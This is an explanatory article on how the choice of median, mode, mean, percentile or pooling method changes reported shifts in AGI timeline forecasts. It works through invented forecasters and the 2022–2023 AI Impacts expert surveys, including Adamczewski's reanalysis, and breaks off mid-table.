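# How the choice of summary statistic changes reported shifts in AGI timeline forecasts

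## Forecasts as probability curves, and the numbers that summarise them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work that people can do. Forecasters define it in different ways. Some ask when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and others ask when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so their forecasts are not interchangeable. Dates for some version of AGI have come from surveys of AI researchers, individual analysts, expert panels and forecasting websites. The public mostly hears how much a forecast has changed since the last one, for example that AGI is now expected three years sooner or two years later.

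Such a figure almost always summarises a spread of probability across many years, usually with some probability left for AGI never arriving. Reducing the spread to one number requires choosing a statistic, such as the median, the most likely year, the mean, or the chance of AGI before some deadline. These depend on different parts of the spread, so they may not move together when a forecaster's view changes, and sometimes they move in opposite directions.

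### Reading one curve

The most convenient way to picture a forecast is as a cumulative curve, also called a cumulative distribution function (CDF). It shows, for each year, the probability that AGI has arrived by then. The curve starts at zero and never falls, because if AGI has arrived by 2030, it has also arrived by 2035. It need not reach 100%.

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035, 50% by 2040, 75% by 2060 and 90% by 2100, where "by 2030" means before the first day of 2030. Joining these points with straight lines gives a probability curve. The height of the curve at a given date is the probability of AGI by that date, so the chance of AGI before 2030 is 10%. A percentile year is the year in which the curve reaches a given height. The 10th percentile year is 2030, the lower quartile (25%) falls in late 2033, and the upper quartile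 (75%) is 2060. The median year is 2040, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to come before 2040 as to come later or not at all.

The modal year is the single most likely year of arrival. It is where a cumulative curve rises fastest, because the curve's rise in a given year is the probability of arrival in that year. The invented curve gains 3.3 percentage points a year up to 2030, 4 points a year through the 2030s, 1.25 a year for the next two decades, and less than 0.4 a year from 2060, so all ten years from 2030 to 2039 tie for the mode. A smoother line through the same five points might peak in 2033 or in 2037. This makes the modal year awkward as a headline number, because it depends on how someone draws the line, and the forecaster never had to state it.

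The early tail of the spread is the part well before the median, and the late tail is the part well after it. Here the early tail is short, with 10% of the probability before 2030, and the late tail is very long, with a quarter beyond 2060. AGI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive arbitrarily late. In a spread like this, the modal year usually comes before the median year, and the median before the mean.

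In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modal year is 2028, though Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Both "2028" and "2030" accurately summarise the curve, but Ord complains that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five.

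People often give a timeline without saying which number they mean. Lewis's *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post from April 2026, starts from that confusion. Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, since the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and the main survey of AI researchers all use it. A reader replied that they usually think in terms of the mode, and that this makes timelines sound shorter.

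### Why the mean year is undefined

Lewis's first instinct was that a "two-year timeline" was an average. The average, or mean, is the sum of each possible arrival year multiplied by its probability. This doesn't work for AGI, because a future in which AGI never comes has no arrival year. If "never" is treated as infinity, any probability of it, even one in a million, makes the mean infinite. If that future is instead treated as having no arrival date, the mean is undefined.

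If the invented forecaster is sure that AGI will come eventually, the mean can be calculated, but it still isn't useful. The 10% left over after 2100 then belongs to some later date. If that date is 2150, the mean year is 2056. If it is 3000, the mean is 2141. The median is 2040 in both cases. The mean therefore depends on whether a very late AGI would come in 2150 or in 3000, and few people have a considered opinion about that.

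The usual fix is a conditional mean, the average arrival date over only those futures in which AGI arrives, or arrives before some final date. For the invented curve, assuming arrival before 2100, it falls in late 2045. Conditioning the median in the same way gives late 2038, a little over a year earlier than the plain median, because the curve reaches 90% by 2100 and half of that, 45%, in late 2038.

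Here the gap is small, but a conditional figure can stay the same even when the forecaster's opinion changes a lot. If the forecaster becomes more doubtful about AGI this century and cuts every probability by a fifth, to 8%, 24%, 40%, 60% and 72%, the plain median moves from 2040 to 2050. The conditional mean and conditional median do not change, because the proportions among the futures where AGI arrives by 2100 are the same as before. A forecaster who gives "never" more than even odds has no median year, but the conditional median is still an ordinary-looking date.

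Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate the share of cancer patients who are cured. Cured patients never relapse, so the survival curve in a trial levels off above zero, and the height of this plateau estimates the cured share. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* (2026) explains that the estimate holds only if doctors follow patients for long enough, because a cured patient and one who will relapse later look alike when the trial stops. In the same way, the leftover 10% in a forecast that stops at 2100 combines the chance that AGI arrives later with the chance that it never arrives.

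When a trial is too short to calculate a full mean, statisticians can use the restricted mean survival time. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* (2020) defines this as the average of patients' survival times, with any time past a fixed cutoff counted as the cutoff. For the invented forecast, counting every arrival after 2100 and every "never" as 2100 gives a restricted mean of 2051. This mean is finite and includes the "never" outcomes, but it depends on an arbitrary final date.

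### Two changes of mind

The forecaster might then revise this forecast in either of two ways. In update A, a striking result raises the probability of AGI by 2030 from 10% to 25% and by 2035 from 30% to 38%, but the probabilities from 2040 on don't change. In update B, the probability by 2030 stays at 10%, but the forecaster expects faster progress in the years after that, so the curve reaches 50% in 2036 instead of 2040. The probabilities for 2060 and 2100 don't change.

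| Statistic | Original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Chance by 2040 | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 10th percentile year | 2030 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lower quartile | 2033 | 2030 | 2032 |
| Modal year | 2030–2039 (tie) | 2027–2029 (tie) | 2030–2035 (tie) |
| Median year | 2040 | 2040 | 2036 |
| Upper quartile | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 |
| Mean, if AGI arrives by 2100 | late 2045 | late 2044 | mid-2044 |

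Under update A, a newspaper that tracks the median would report no change. One that tracks the chance of AGI before 2030 would report that this chance had risen to two and a half times its earlier value, and one that tracks the modal year would report that the most likely date had moved from the 2030s to the 2020s. Under update B, the median moves four years earlier, but the chance of AGI before 2030 does not change. The conditional mean moves by a little over a year in both cases, so it does not distinguish between these two quite different updates.

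Summary statistics can just as easily move in opposite directions. If the forecaster raises the 2030 figure to 20% and lowers the 2040 figure to 45%, the near-term chance doubles while the median moves more than three years later. A forecaster could coherently believe this, perhaps because they expect the current approach either to work soon or to stall.

### The slope rule

One piece of arithmetic accounts for all of this. Write *F*(*t*) for the height of the curve at year *t* and *f*(*t*) for its slope there, in points per year. Let *t*ₚ be the year at which the curve reaches probability *p*. New evidence then lifts the curve at that year by a small amount Δ*F*. The curve at *t*ₚ is now too high, and to get back down to *p* one has to walk left, losing about *f*(*t*ₚ) for every year walked. So the percentile year moves by

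$$\Delta t_p \approx -\frac{\Delta F(t_p)}{f(t_p)}$$

where the minus sign says that a higher probability means an earlier year. The result is a standard one. *Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based Causal Inference* (2022) lists a version of it as a textbook lemma, with the density at the quantile (the slope of the cumulative curve) in the denominator.

If a forecaster's cumulative probability at the old median date rises by 5 percentage points, the median moves five years earlier if the curve is climbing by 1 point a year there, and six months earlier if it is climbing by 10. Two forecasters who give the same evidence equal weight can therefore report changes in their medians that differ by a factor of ten.

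In update A the curve does not change at 2040, so the numerator is zero and the median stays the same, whatever happens at 2030. Update B needs the exact version of the rule, which uses the average slope over the years the median crosses, because the change is large and the curve bends sharply at 2040. The old curve stood at 34% in 2036 and climbed 4 points a year from then to 2040. Raising the 2036 figure to 50% takes 16 points, and 16 divided by 4 gives a shift of four years. The size of the change in probability depends on the year at which it is measured. At 2040 the new curve is only 4 points higher, at about 54%, but it climbs by barely 1 point a year between 2036 and 2040, which again gives four years.

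Real curves differ enough in slope for this to matter. Ord reckons that Kokotajlo's forecast puts 35% on the presidential term from 2029 to 2033, or nearly 9 points a year. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He gives about a one in five chance of this in the next five years, so his curve rises by roughly 4 points a year between then and the median. If both men added the same 5 points of probability, Kokotajlo's median would come forward by about seven months and Ord's by about fourteen, even though they had changed their minds equally.

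The late percentiles move the most. Between 2060 and 2100 the invented curve climbs by under 0.4 points a year, and lifting that stretch by 5 points would bring the 90th percentile year forward by thirteen years. A large shift in someone's 90th percentile may therefore reflect only a small change in their view of the far future. The rule also converts years back into probability, which can show that a reported shift is smaller than it sounds. If the curve climbs by 2 points a year around its median, a two-year move in the median comes to about 4 points of probability.

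### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

Most published numbers come from groups, and a group can be unsure in two ways. Each member may hold a wide spread of probability. The members may also hold curves that lie far apart. Three invented forecasters show the difference, with their chances of AGI by each year in percent:

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
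| Ana | 50 | 80 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 2030 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 2050 |
| Carla | 3 | 11 | 25 | 40 | 50 | 2060 |
| Mean of the three | 21 | 37 | 50 | 63 | 70 | 2040 |

Ana is fairly sure of her forecast, but Ben and Carla each think AGI could come in the 2030s or well after 2060. One way to summarise the group is to take the median of individual forecasts, which is the middle of the three median years, 2050. Another is to combine all three curves into one, called a pooled distribution, and read its median. Mean pooling averages the three probabilities at each year, as in the last row, and gives a pooled median of 2040. Median pooling takes the middle probability at each year, which here reproduces Ben's curve and so gives 2050 again.

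The two methods give answers ten years apart because only mean pooling takes into account how confident each forecaster is. The median of individual forecasts is the middle of the three medians, so it would be 2050 whether Ana's median were 2030 or 2049. The mean-pooled curve reaches 50% in 2040, when the three forecasters' probabilities add up to 150 points, and 95 of those points come from Ana.

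Which group figure shifts more also depends on who changes their view. If Ana adopts Ben's view, the mean-pooled median moves from 2040 to 2053, while the median of individual forecasts stays at 2050. If Ana keeps her view and Ben adopts Carla's, the median of individual forecasts moves from 2050 to 2060, while the pooled median moves by a year and a half.

Whether disagreement between forecasters should widen a pooled curve is a modelling choice, one that epidemiologists routinely face when they combine outbreak forecasts. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, show that under mean pooling the variance of the pooled distribution (a measure of its width) equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. One of their examples combines a forecast centred on 100 cases, with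 a standard deviation of 10, and another centred on 120, with a standard deviation of 5. The individual variances average 62.5 and the disagreement adds 100, so most of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the forecasts rather than the uncertainty within each. Howerton and colleagues hold that including the disagreement is right if each forecast describes a real possibility, but wrong if the forecasts are noisy estimates of one underlying truth, in which case averaging should cancel the noise.

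Both sources of width are large in AGI forecasts. Ord compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, three analysts with very different medians for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and finds that their curves overlap a good deal. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates the two sources in a reanalysis of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The pooled curve gives a 20% chance that machines could do all human tasks or occupations by 2048, but a quarter of the respondents put that chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. A single curve can't show this disagreement, so Adamczewski draws a shaded band around the pooled curve to show the range of opinion.

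Averaging people's years directly is worse than averaging their probabilities. The same survey asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For the automation of every occupation, the median was 70 years and the mean about 784,000, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

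Readers can also mistake a narrow range of medians for confidence. If Ana and Carla both adopted Ben's curve, all three medians would be 2050 and the range of medians would be zero. But all three people would still give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance of not arriving by 2060.

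## The 2023 survey of AI researchers: how pooling the answers changes the 50% year

One of the best-known group forecasts of AGI comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, 2,778 AI researchers took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round. The same method gave 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers gave a headline year of 2073. All three dates come from the same survey, so the differences between them don't reflect respondents changing their minds.

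### Who answered, and which questions they saw

AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It emailed 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in their 2024 preprint that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and they expected human-level AI about eleven years earlier than everyone else. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that this bias would make the published dates slightly too late. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but Adamczewski's reanalysis uses the 2023 answers.

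The survey assigned questions to respondents at random. On timelines, 1,714 people answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The two 50% years are about seventy years apart, although they should be close together because occupations are more or less bundles of tasks.

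Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations question produced later dates than the tasks question. They note that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents also gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

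The survey also randomly assigned respondents to one of two question forms. Half had to say in how many years the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities form). The other half had to give a probability for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead (the fixed-years form). For tasks, the last interval was 40 years instead of 50, because the team kept a mistake from an earlier round for consistency. Although both forms ask for three points on the same curve, the pooled answers for tasks reached 50% in 17 years with fixed probabilities and in 34 years with fixed years. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight, which gives 24 years, or 2047.

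### The answers before any curve fitting

Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers, and they give the cleanest comparison of means and medians because they involve no modelling. These are the probabilities from the fixed-years half:

| Milestone and horizon | Mean answer | Median answer | 15th to 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10 years | 18.3% | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| All tasks, 20 years | 34.7% | 30% | 4% to 75% |
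| All tasks, 40 years | 54.6% | 50% | 10% to 95% |
| All occupations, 10 years | 6.0% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| All occupations, 20 years | 12.3% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
| All occupations, 50 years | 24.7% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

The mean is higher than the median in every row. For occupations within ten years, someone could truthfully report that the typical researcher sees no chance, or that researchers on average see a 6% chance. At least half answered 0%, so the median is 0%, but at least 15% answered 10% or more, which raises the mean.

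The half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities answered in years. Their mean answer was 1,310 years for tasks and about 784,000 for occupations, while the medians were 20 and 70.

Some of this arises because Grace and colleagues entered the few answers of "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years. About half of the 774 people who got the occupations question were asked to answer in years, so three such answers would be enough to produce a mean of roughly 775,000. On the tasks question, even one "never" would have pushed the mean above 100,000, so someone must have typed a very large number to produce the mean of 1,310. A single answer of a million years would account for most of it.

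Mean and median years had already come apart in an earlier survey. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about 550 people when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 170 who replied picked a year between 2012 and 5000 for each of three probabilities, or ticked "never". Their answers for a 50% chance were:

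| Group | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 2040 | 2073 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 2092 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2050 | 2097 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 2050 | 2072 |
| Everyone | 2040 | 2081 |

The AGI enthusiasts' median year for such machines was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors, but their mean year was one year later. Müller and Bostrom attribute the later means to outliers, which can only fall on the late side.

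The reported mean and median both leave out the "never" answers. This hardly matters for the 50% year, where only seven people answered "never", but 28 did for the 90% year. The reported median of 2075 for a 90% chance is the middle answer of the 142 people who named a year. Counting the other 28 as later than all of these would have moved the median to a somewhat later year, the one that about 60% of the 142 answers fall on or before. Including the 28 in the mean would have required making up a year for "never", as the ESPAI team later did.

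### From three answers to one pooled curve

ESPAI averages probabilities instead of years, so an answer of "never" has little effect on the result. Grace and colleagues treat "never" as 100 million years, which adds about zero to the average probability for 2050, as a billion years would. They say their results don't depend on the number they chose.

To average probabilities for 2050, however, one needs a probability for 2050 from everybody, and each person gave only three points. So the team first turned each person's three points into a complete cumulative curve. They used the gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long late tail. Its cumulative form is

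$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where *t* is the number of years from the survey and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total come to 1. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape *k* sets how it begins: above 1, the curve starts out flat and then steepens, and at 1 or below it rises fastest at the start. For each respondent, a computer looks for the *k* and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities as small as possible:

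$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(p_j-F(t_j)\bigr)^2$$

A respondent who gave the median answers on tasks would put the chance at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

Other respondents' answers fit badly because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, which can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the curve goes exactly through two of the points and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave 90% for a date 150 years away, and the fitted curve gave that date more than 99.9%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. This can happen because the squared-gap formula penalizes a five-point gap near 99% no more than one near 50%.

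Adamczewski tried the log loss, which counts gaps near 0% and 100% much more heavily, and a family of flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither made much difference to the pooled result. Adamczewski does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough. Averaging also limits the effect of poor fits. A jump from 90% to nearly 100% is a huge change in odds, but it adds only about ten points to one person's probability. If 15% of respondents had errors of that size in the same direction, the average would move by about 1.5 points.

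Once all *N* respondents have a curve, mean pooling combines them into one:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

The fitted curves are less reliable for late dates. On occupations, the fixed-years half were not asked about any date after 2073, and their average probability for that year was only 24.7%. The published 50% year of 2116 therefore depends partly on how the curves continue after 2073. Every gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so someone who believes there is a real chance that machines will never do every job is given a curve on which they do it very late. Adamczewski's alternative curves offer some reassurance because they hardly changed the pooled result, but they also extrapolate beyond the third point.

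### Adamczewski's reanalysis: merging and pooling

Adamczewski changed the numbers mainly by merging the tasks and occupations answers into a single group and by using median pooling instead of mean pooling. Switching to flexible curves had little effect. The first two rows and the last row of this table come from the reanalysis, where rerunning the published method gave 2110 for occupations instead of 2116. The third row is reconstructed from the first two.

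| Wording | Pooling | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Mean (reconstructed) | mid-to-late 2030s | 2070s | well after 2110 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Almost all of the 26-year delay in the 50% year between the first row and the last comes from merging the tasks and occupations groups, rather than from median pooling. The reconstruction uses the fact that, under mean pooling, if two groups count equally, the merged group's curve is the average of their curves. In 2110, the tasks curve is at 80% and the occupations curve at 50%, so the merged curve is at 65%. In 2051, the occupations curve is at 20% and the tasks curve a little above 50%, so the merged curve is at about 36%. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% in 2079. Both curves flatten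 as they rise, so the true crossing is probably some years earlier, close to the 2073 that median pooling gives.

Adamczewski also drew separate median-pooled curves for the task and occupation wordings, and notes that their 50% years are very similar to the published 2047 and 2116. In this survey, then, the choice between mean and median pooling hardly changes the 50% year. It can matter more in other cases, as with Ana, Ben and Carla, whose two pooled curves reached 50% ten years apart.

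The pooling method does change how far the curve spreads out. With median pooling, the merged curve goes from 20% in 2048 to 80% in 2103, a span of 55 years. With mean pooling, it is at about 35% in 2048 and between 60% and 65% in 2103. The mean-pooled curve for tasks alone takes 79 years to go from 20% to 80%, and the one for occupations takes almost 800.

### Why the median curve starts lower and ends higher

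Adamczewski found the same pattern for tasks, for occupations as a whole and for each of the four specific jobs. The median-pooled curve starts below the mean-pooled curve and later overtakes it.

Five invented forecasters, each certain of a date, show how this happens. They expect AGI in 2030, 2040, 2060, 2100 and 2200. The mean-pooled curve rises by 20 points at each of those dates, reaching 100% in 2200. The median-pooled curve stays at 0% until 2060, because three of the five give AGI no chance of arriving sooner, and then jumps to 100%. Both methods give 2060 as the median year, but the median-pooled curve hides the 170-year spread in the forecasts and makes the group look certain.

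The ESPAI answers show a milder version of this pattern. For occupations in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give probabilities near zero and a small minority give high ones, which raises the mean but leaves the median near zero. Around 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2200 the median has passed the mean. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, so the median is too, but a minority of low curves still holds the mean down. The answers about tasks are less skewed and never form two clear clusters, so the mean and median curves are closer together.

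The minority of low curves also explains why the mean-pooled curve does not reach 80% until 2843. Mean pooling averages the respondents' probabilities, so if 20% of respondents had curves that stayed near zero for centuries, the pooled curve could not reach 80% until those curves began to rise, however sure everyone else was.

### Medians of years and medians of probabilities

Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the middle probability at each year or the middle year at each probability.

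Suppose the number of respondents is odd. The median probability for 2060 is at least 30% if and only if more than half of the respondents give 2060 a probability of at least 30%. Those are the respondents whose own curves reach 30% by 2060, and they make up more than half of the group if and only if the median of all the respondents' 30% years is 2060 or earlier. The same argument works for every year and every probability, so the two methods produce the same curve.

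Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem and asked readers for a proof. Hora, Fransen, Hawkins and Susel had already published one in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) generalises the result to medians taken along any sloping line across the graph and states the condition that the number of curves is odd. With an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, and averaging two probabilities is not the same as averaging two years. With well over a thousand respondents, the two middle values are so close that this makes no practical difference.

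With means, the pooled forecast depends on whether the probabilities or the values are averaged. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell-shaped forecasts centred on different values. Averaging their probabilities gives a distribution with two humps, one for each forecast. Averaging the values at each probability gives a single hump in between. Applied to the AGI survey, the second method would average everyone's 10% years, then everyone's 50% years, and so on. According to Adamczewski's table of raw answers, even the average 10% year for occupations would be about 508,000 years away, because a few people wrote "never" or enormous numbers.

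### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters favour a third way of pooling probabilities. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies all *N* odds together, takes the *N*th root, and converts the result back:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/N}$$

The geometric mean of odds is attractive because it reflects the difference between unlikely and very unlikely. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who put 1% and 10% on an event. Their ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If the first person lowers their estimate to 0.1%, a tenth of what it was, the ordinary mean barely moves, to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%.

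The method fails when someone answers 0% or 100%. One answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled probability is 0% whatever the others answer. One answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the pooled probability 100%. If both are present, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. In ESPAI, at least half of the fixed-years respondents gave 0% for all occupations within ten years, and in the merged data at least a quarter of the curves are at about 100% by 2103.

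Computer rounding makes the problem slightly worse. A computer can store a probability as small as a billionth of a billionth, but it rounds a probability that is the same distance below 1 to exactly 1. As a result, extreme confidence that AGI will come counts for more than equally extreme confidence that it won't.

One repair is to cap the answers, for instance by replacing everything below 1% with 1% and everything above 99% with 99%. Adamczewski tried this as an experiment but rejected it for a headline figure, because the result depends heavily on the cap and the data give no basis for choosing one. The geometric mean of odds came out close to the ordinary mean when the cap stood at odds of about 1 to 10, which replaces every probability below roughly 10% with 10% and every probability above roughly 90% with 90%. Half of the respondents had named the years at which they would reach 10%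 and 90%, so it would be odd to treat those probabilities as too extreme to believe. Mean pooling of the ESPAI answers has roughly the same effect as this cap, even though no one chose to apply it.

### Mean or median

The case for mean pooling is that its result has a clear meaning, as the probability one would hold after picking a respondent at random and adopting their view. It also preserves the disagreement among respondents. By Howerton and colleagues' distinction, this is right if the different views describe real possibilities and wrong if they are noisy measurements of the same thing. The spread in ESPAI answers includes both real disagreement and noise. A researcher who expects full automation in the 2030s and one who expects it after 2200 really do disagree about AI. But two random halves of the same population also gave answers that differed by a factor of two because of how the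 question was asked, and that part of the spread is noise.

Some theory also favours the median. *From the Editor* (2013), in the journal *Decision Analysis*, introduced an article by Hora and colleagues as an argument that median pooling works better than averaging probabilities. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* summarises their result for well-calibrated forecasters, meaning people whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. It reports that the median-pooled curve is too spread out, but less miscalibrated than the mean-pooled curve.

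The premise is doubtful for AI researchers guessing about AGI. In the merged data, a quarter of the curves reach about 100% by 2103, while another quarter are still at 25% or lower. Many of these researchers must be badly overconfident, so the extra width from mean pooling may be a useful correction. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting and that the size of the framing effects is evidence against the accuracy of the answers.

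Both methods have problems in the late tail. Mean pooling puts the 80% year for occupations 820 years after the survey, and very few respondents can have had any opinion about the 29th century. Median pooling gives 2103, which looks reasonable but hides the quarter of respondents who see a chance of 25% or less by that date. The early tail probably matters more to anyone who has to prepare for AGI. There the median can stay near zero for years while a sizeable minority is already worried, as with occupations, where the median chance within a decade is 0%.

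Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that median pooling is an improvement and calls the ordinary mean a reasonable option. Adamczewski's confidence is "very high" for showing the range of opinion and "high" for the flexible curves.

### Whether to merge the two wordings

Merging the task and occupation answers has the largest effect on the 50% year, so it needs at least as much justification as the pooling method. Adamczewski rates the confidence in it as "moderate". The argument for merging starts with how people use the survey. Of the first twenty articles on Google Scholar that cited the 2023 results, seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. Publishing two separate numbers was meant to convey uncertainty, but it let most of these writers report only the earlier one.

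One objection to merging the answers is that neither group of respondents gave the resulting 50% year, 2073. If the two wordings describe the same event, the seventy-year gap is a framing effect, and averaging the answers makes sense. If people read "occupations" as including physical work or actual adoption, as Grace and colleagues think possible, then 2073 combines answers to two different questions. A separate calculation in the journal version of the paper supports the earlier date, from the tasks wording. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, and extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for tasks than to the 93 for occupations. But each projection covered only one area of AI, which is a lower bar than every task.

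Adamczewski replies that the published curves already merge conflicting answers, because they combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities halves. Anyone who objects to merging on principle would have to report four curves, two for each wording. Another reply, which Adamczewski considers rather philosophical, is that if expert opinion on the date depends this much on phrasing, it is unstable or doesn't exist in any precise form.

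Merging the tasks and occupations answers also requires choosing how to weight them. More than twice as many people answered the tasks question, so Adamczewski resampled the occupations answers until the two groups counted equally. If each person counted equally instead, the tasks group would have 69% of the weight. With mean pooling and straight lines between the published points, the merged curve would then reach 50% in about 2067, compared with 2079 under equal group weights.

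## The 2022 and 2023 surveys compared at 10% and at 50%

ESPAI asked nearly identical timing questions in 2022 and 2023, so the two rounds show how far AI researchers changed their minds in a year. The first ran from June to August 2022 and drew 738 responses, a 17% response rate. The second ran in October 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues pooled both rounds by averaging the fitted curves, and published these years, with 2016 for comparison:

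| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| All tasks, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| All occupations, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 | 13 years earlier |
| All occupations, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

They give no 90% years. A 90% year for occupations would mean little, since Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers does not reach even 80% until 2843.

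The abstract by Grace and colleagues gives 10% years for 2023 but describes the change between surveys only at 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, also reports the change only at 50% in its summary, citing the 13-year shift for tasks and the move from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. The review also describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption.

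Someone who followed only the 10% year for tasks would have heard that forecasts had barely moved.

### Years, percentages and points of probability

The gap between 2 years and 13 shrinks if one measures each change against the time that respondents expected to wait. Subtracting the survey year from each published year gives:

| | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Wait shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
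| All tasks, 10% | 7 years | 4 years | 43% |
| All tasks, 50% | 38 years | 24 years | 37% |
| All occupations, 10% | 28 years | 14 years | 50% |
| All occupations, 50% | 142 years | 93 years | 35% |

On this measure, the early tail moved at least as much as the median. The 43% fall in the 10% wait is imprecise, because rounding by half a year at each end could make it anything from about 30% to just over 50%. But both task figures are consistent with every respondent deciding that everything would take 37% less time. The 10% wait would then have dropped from 7 years to 4.4, which gives 2027, and the 50% wait from 38 years to 24, which gives 2047. So a 2-year move at 10% alongside a 13-year move at 50% is not evidence that researchers left their near-term views unchanged. For occupations, the 10% wait fell by a larger proportion than the 50% wait.

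Percentage changes in the wait also have a drawback, because the wait shortens as time passes even if the forecast date stays the same. In 2016 the 50% year for tasks was 2061, 45 years away. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) put it 37 years away, in 2059, and described the timeline as "about eight years shorter", although the date had moved by two years. Grace and colleagues later changed the 2022 figure to 2060 after small corrections to the code and the data cleaning, which reduced the shift in the date to one year.

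The third measure is the probability by a given date. Most of these probabilities are unpublished, so the ranges below are estimates. They come from joining the published points, together with Adamczewski's 20% and 80% years for 2023, both with straight lines and with log-logistic curves (a standard shape that rises quickly and has a long late tail).

| Chance of | 2022 | 2023 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
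| All tasks by 2030 | 11–12% | about 18% | 6 |
| All tasks by 2050 | 37–40% | 51–53% | 13–14 |
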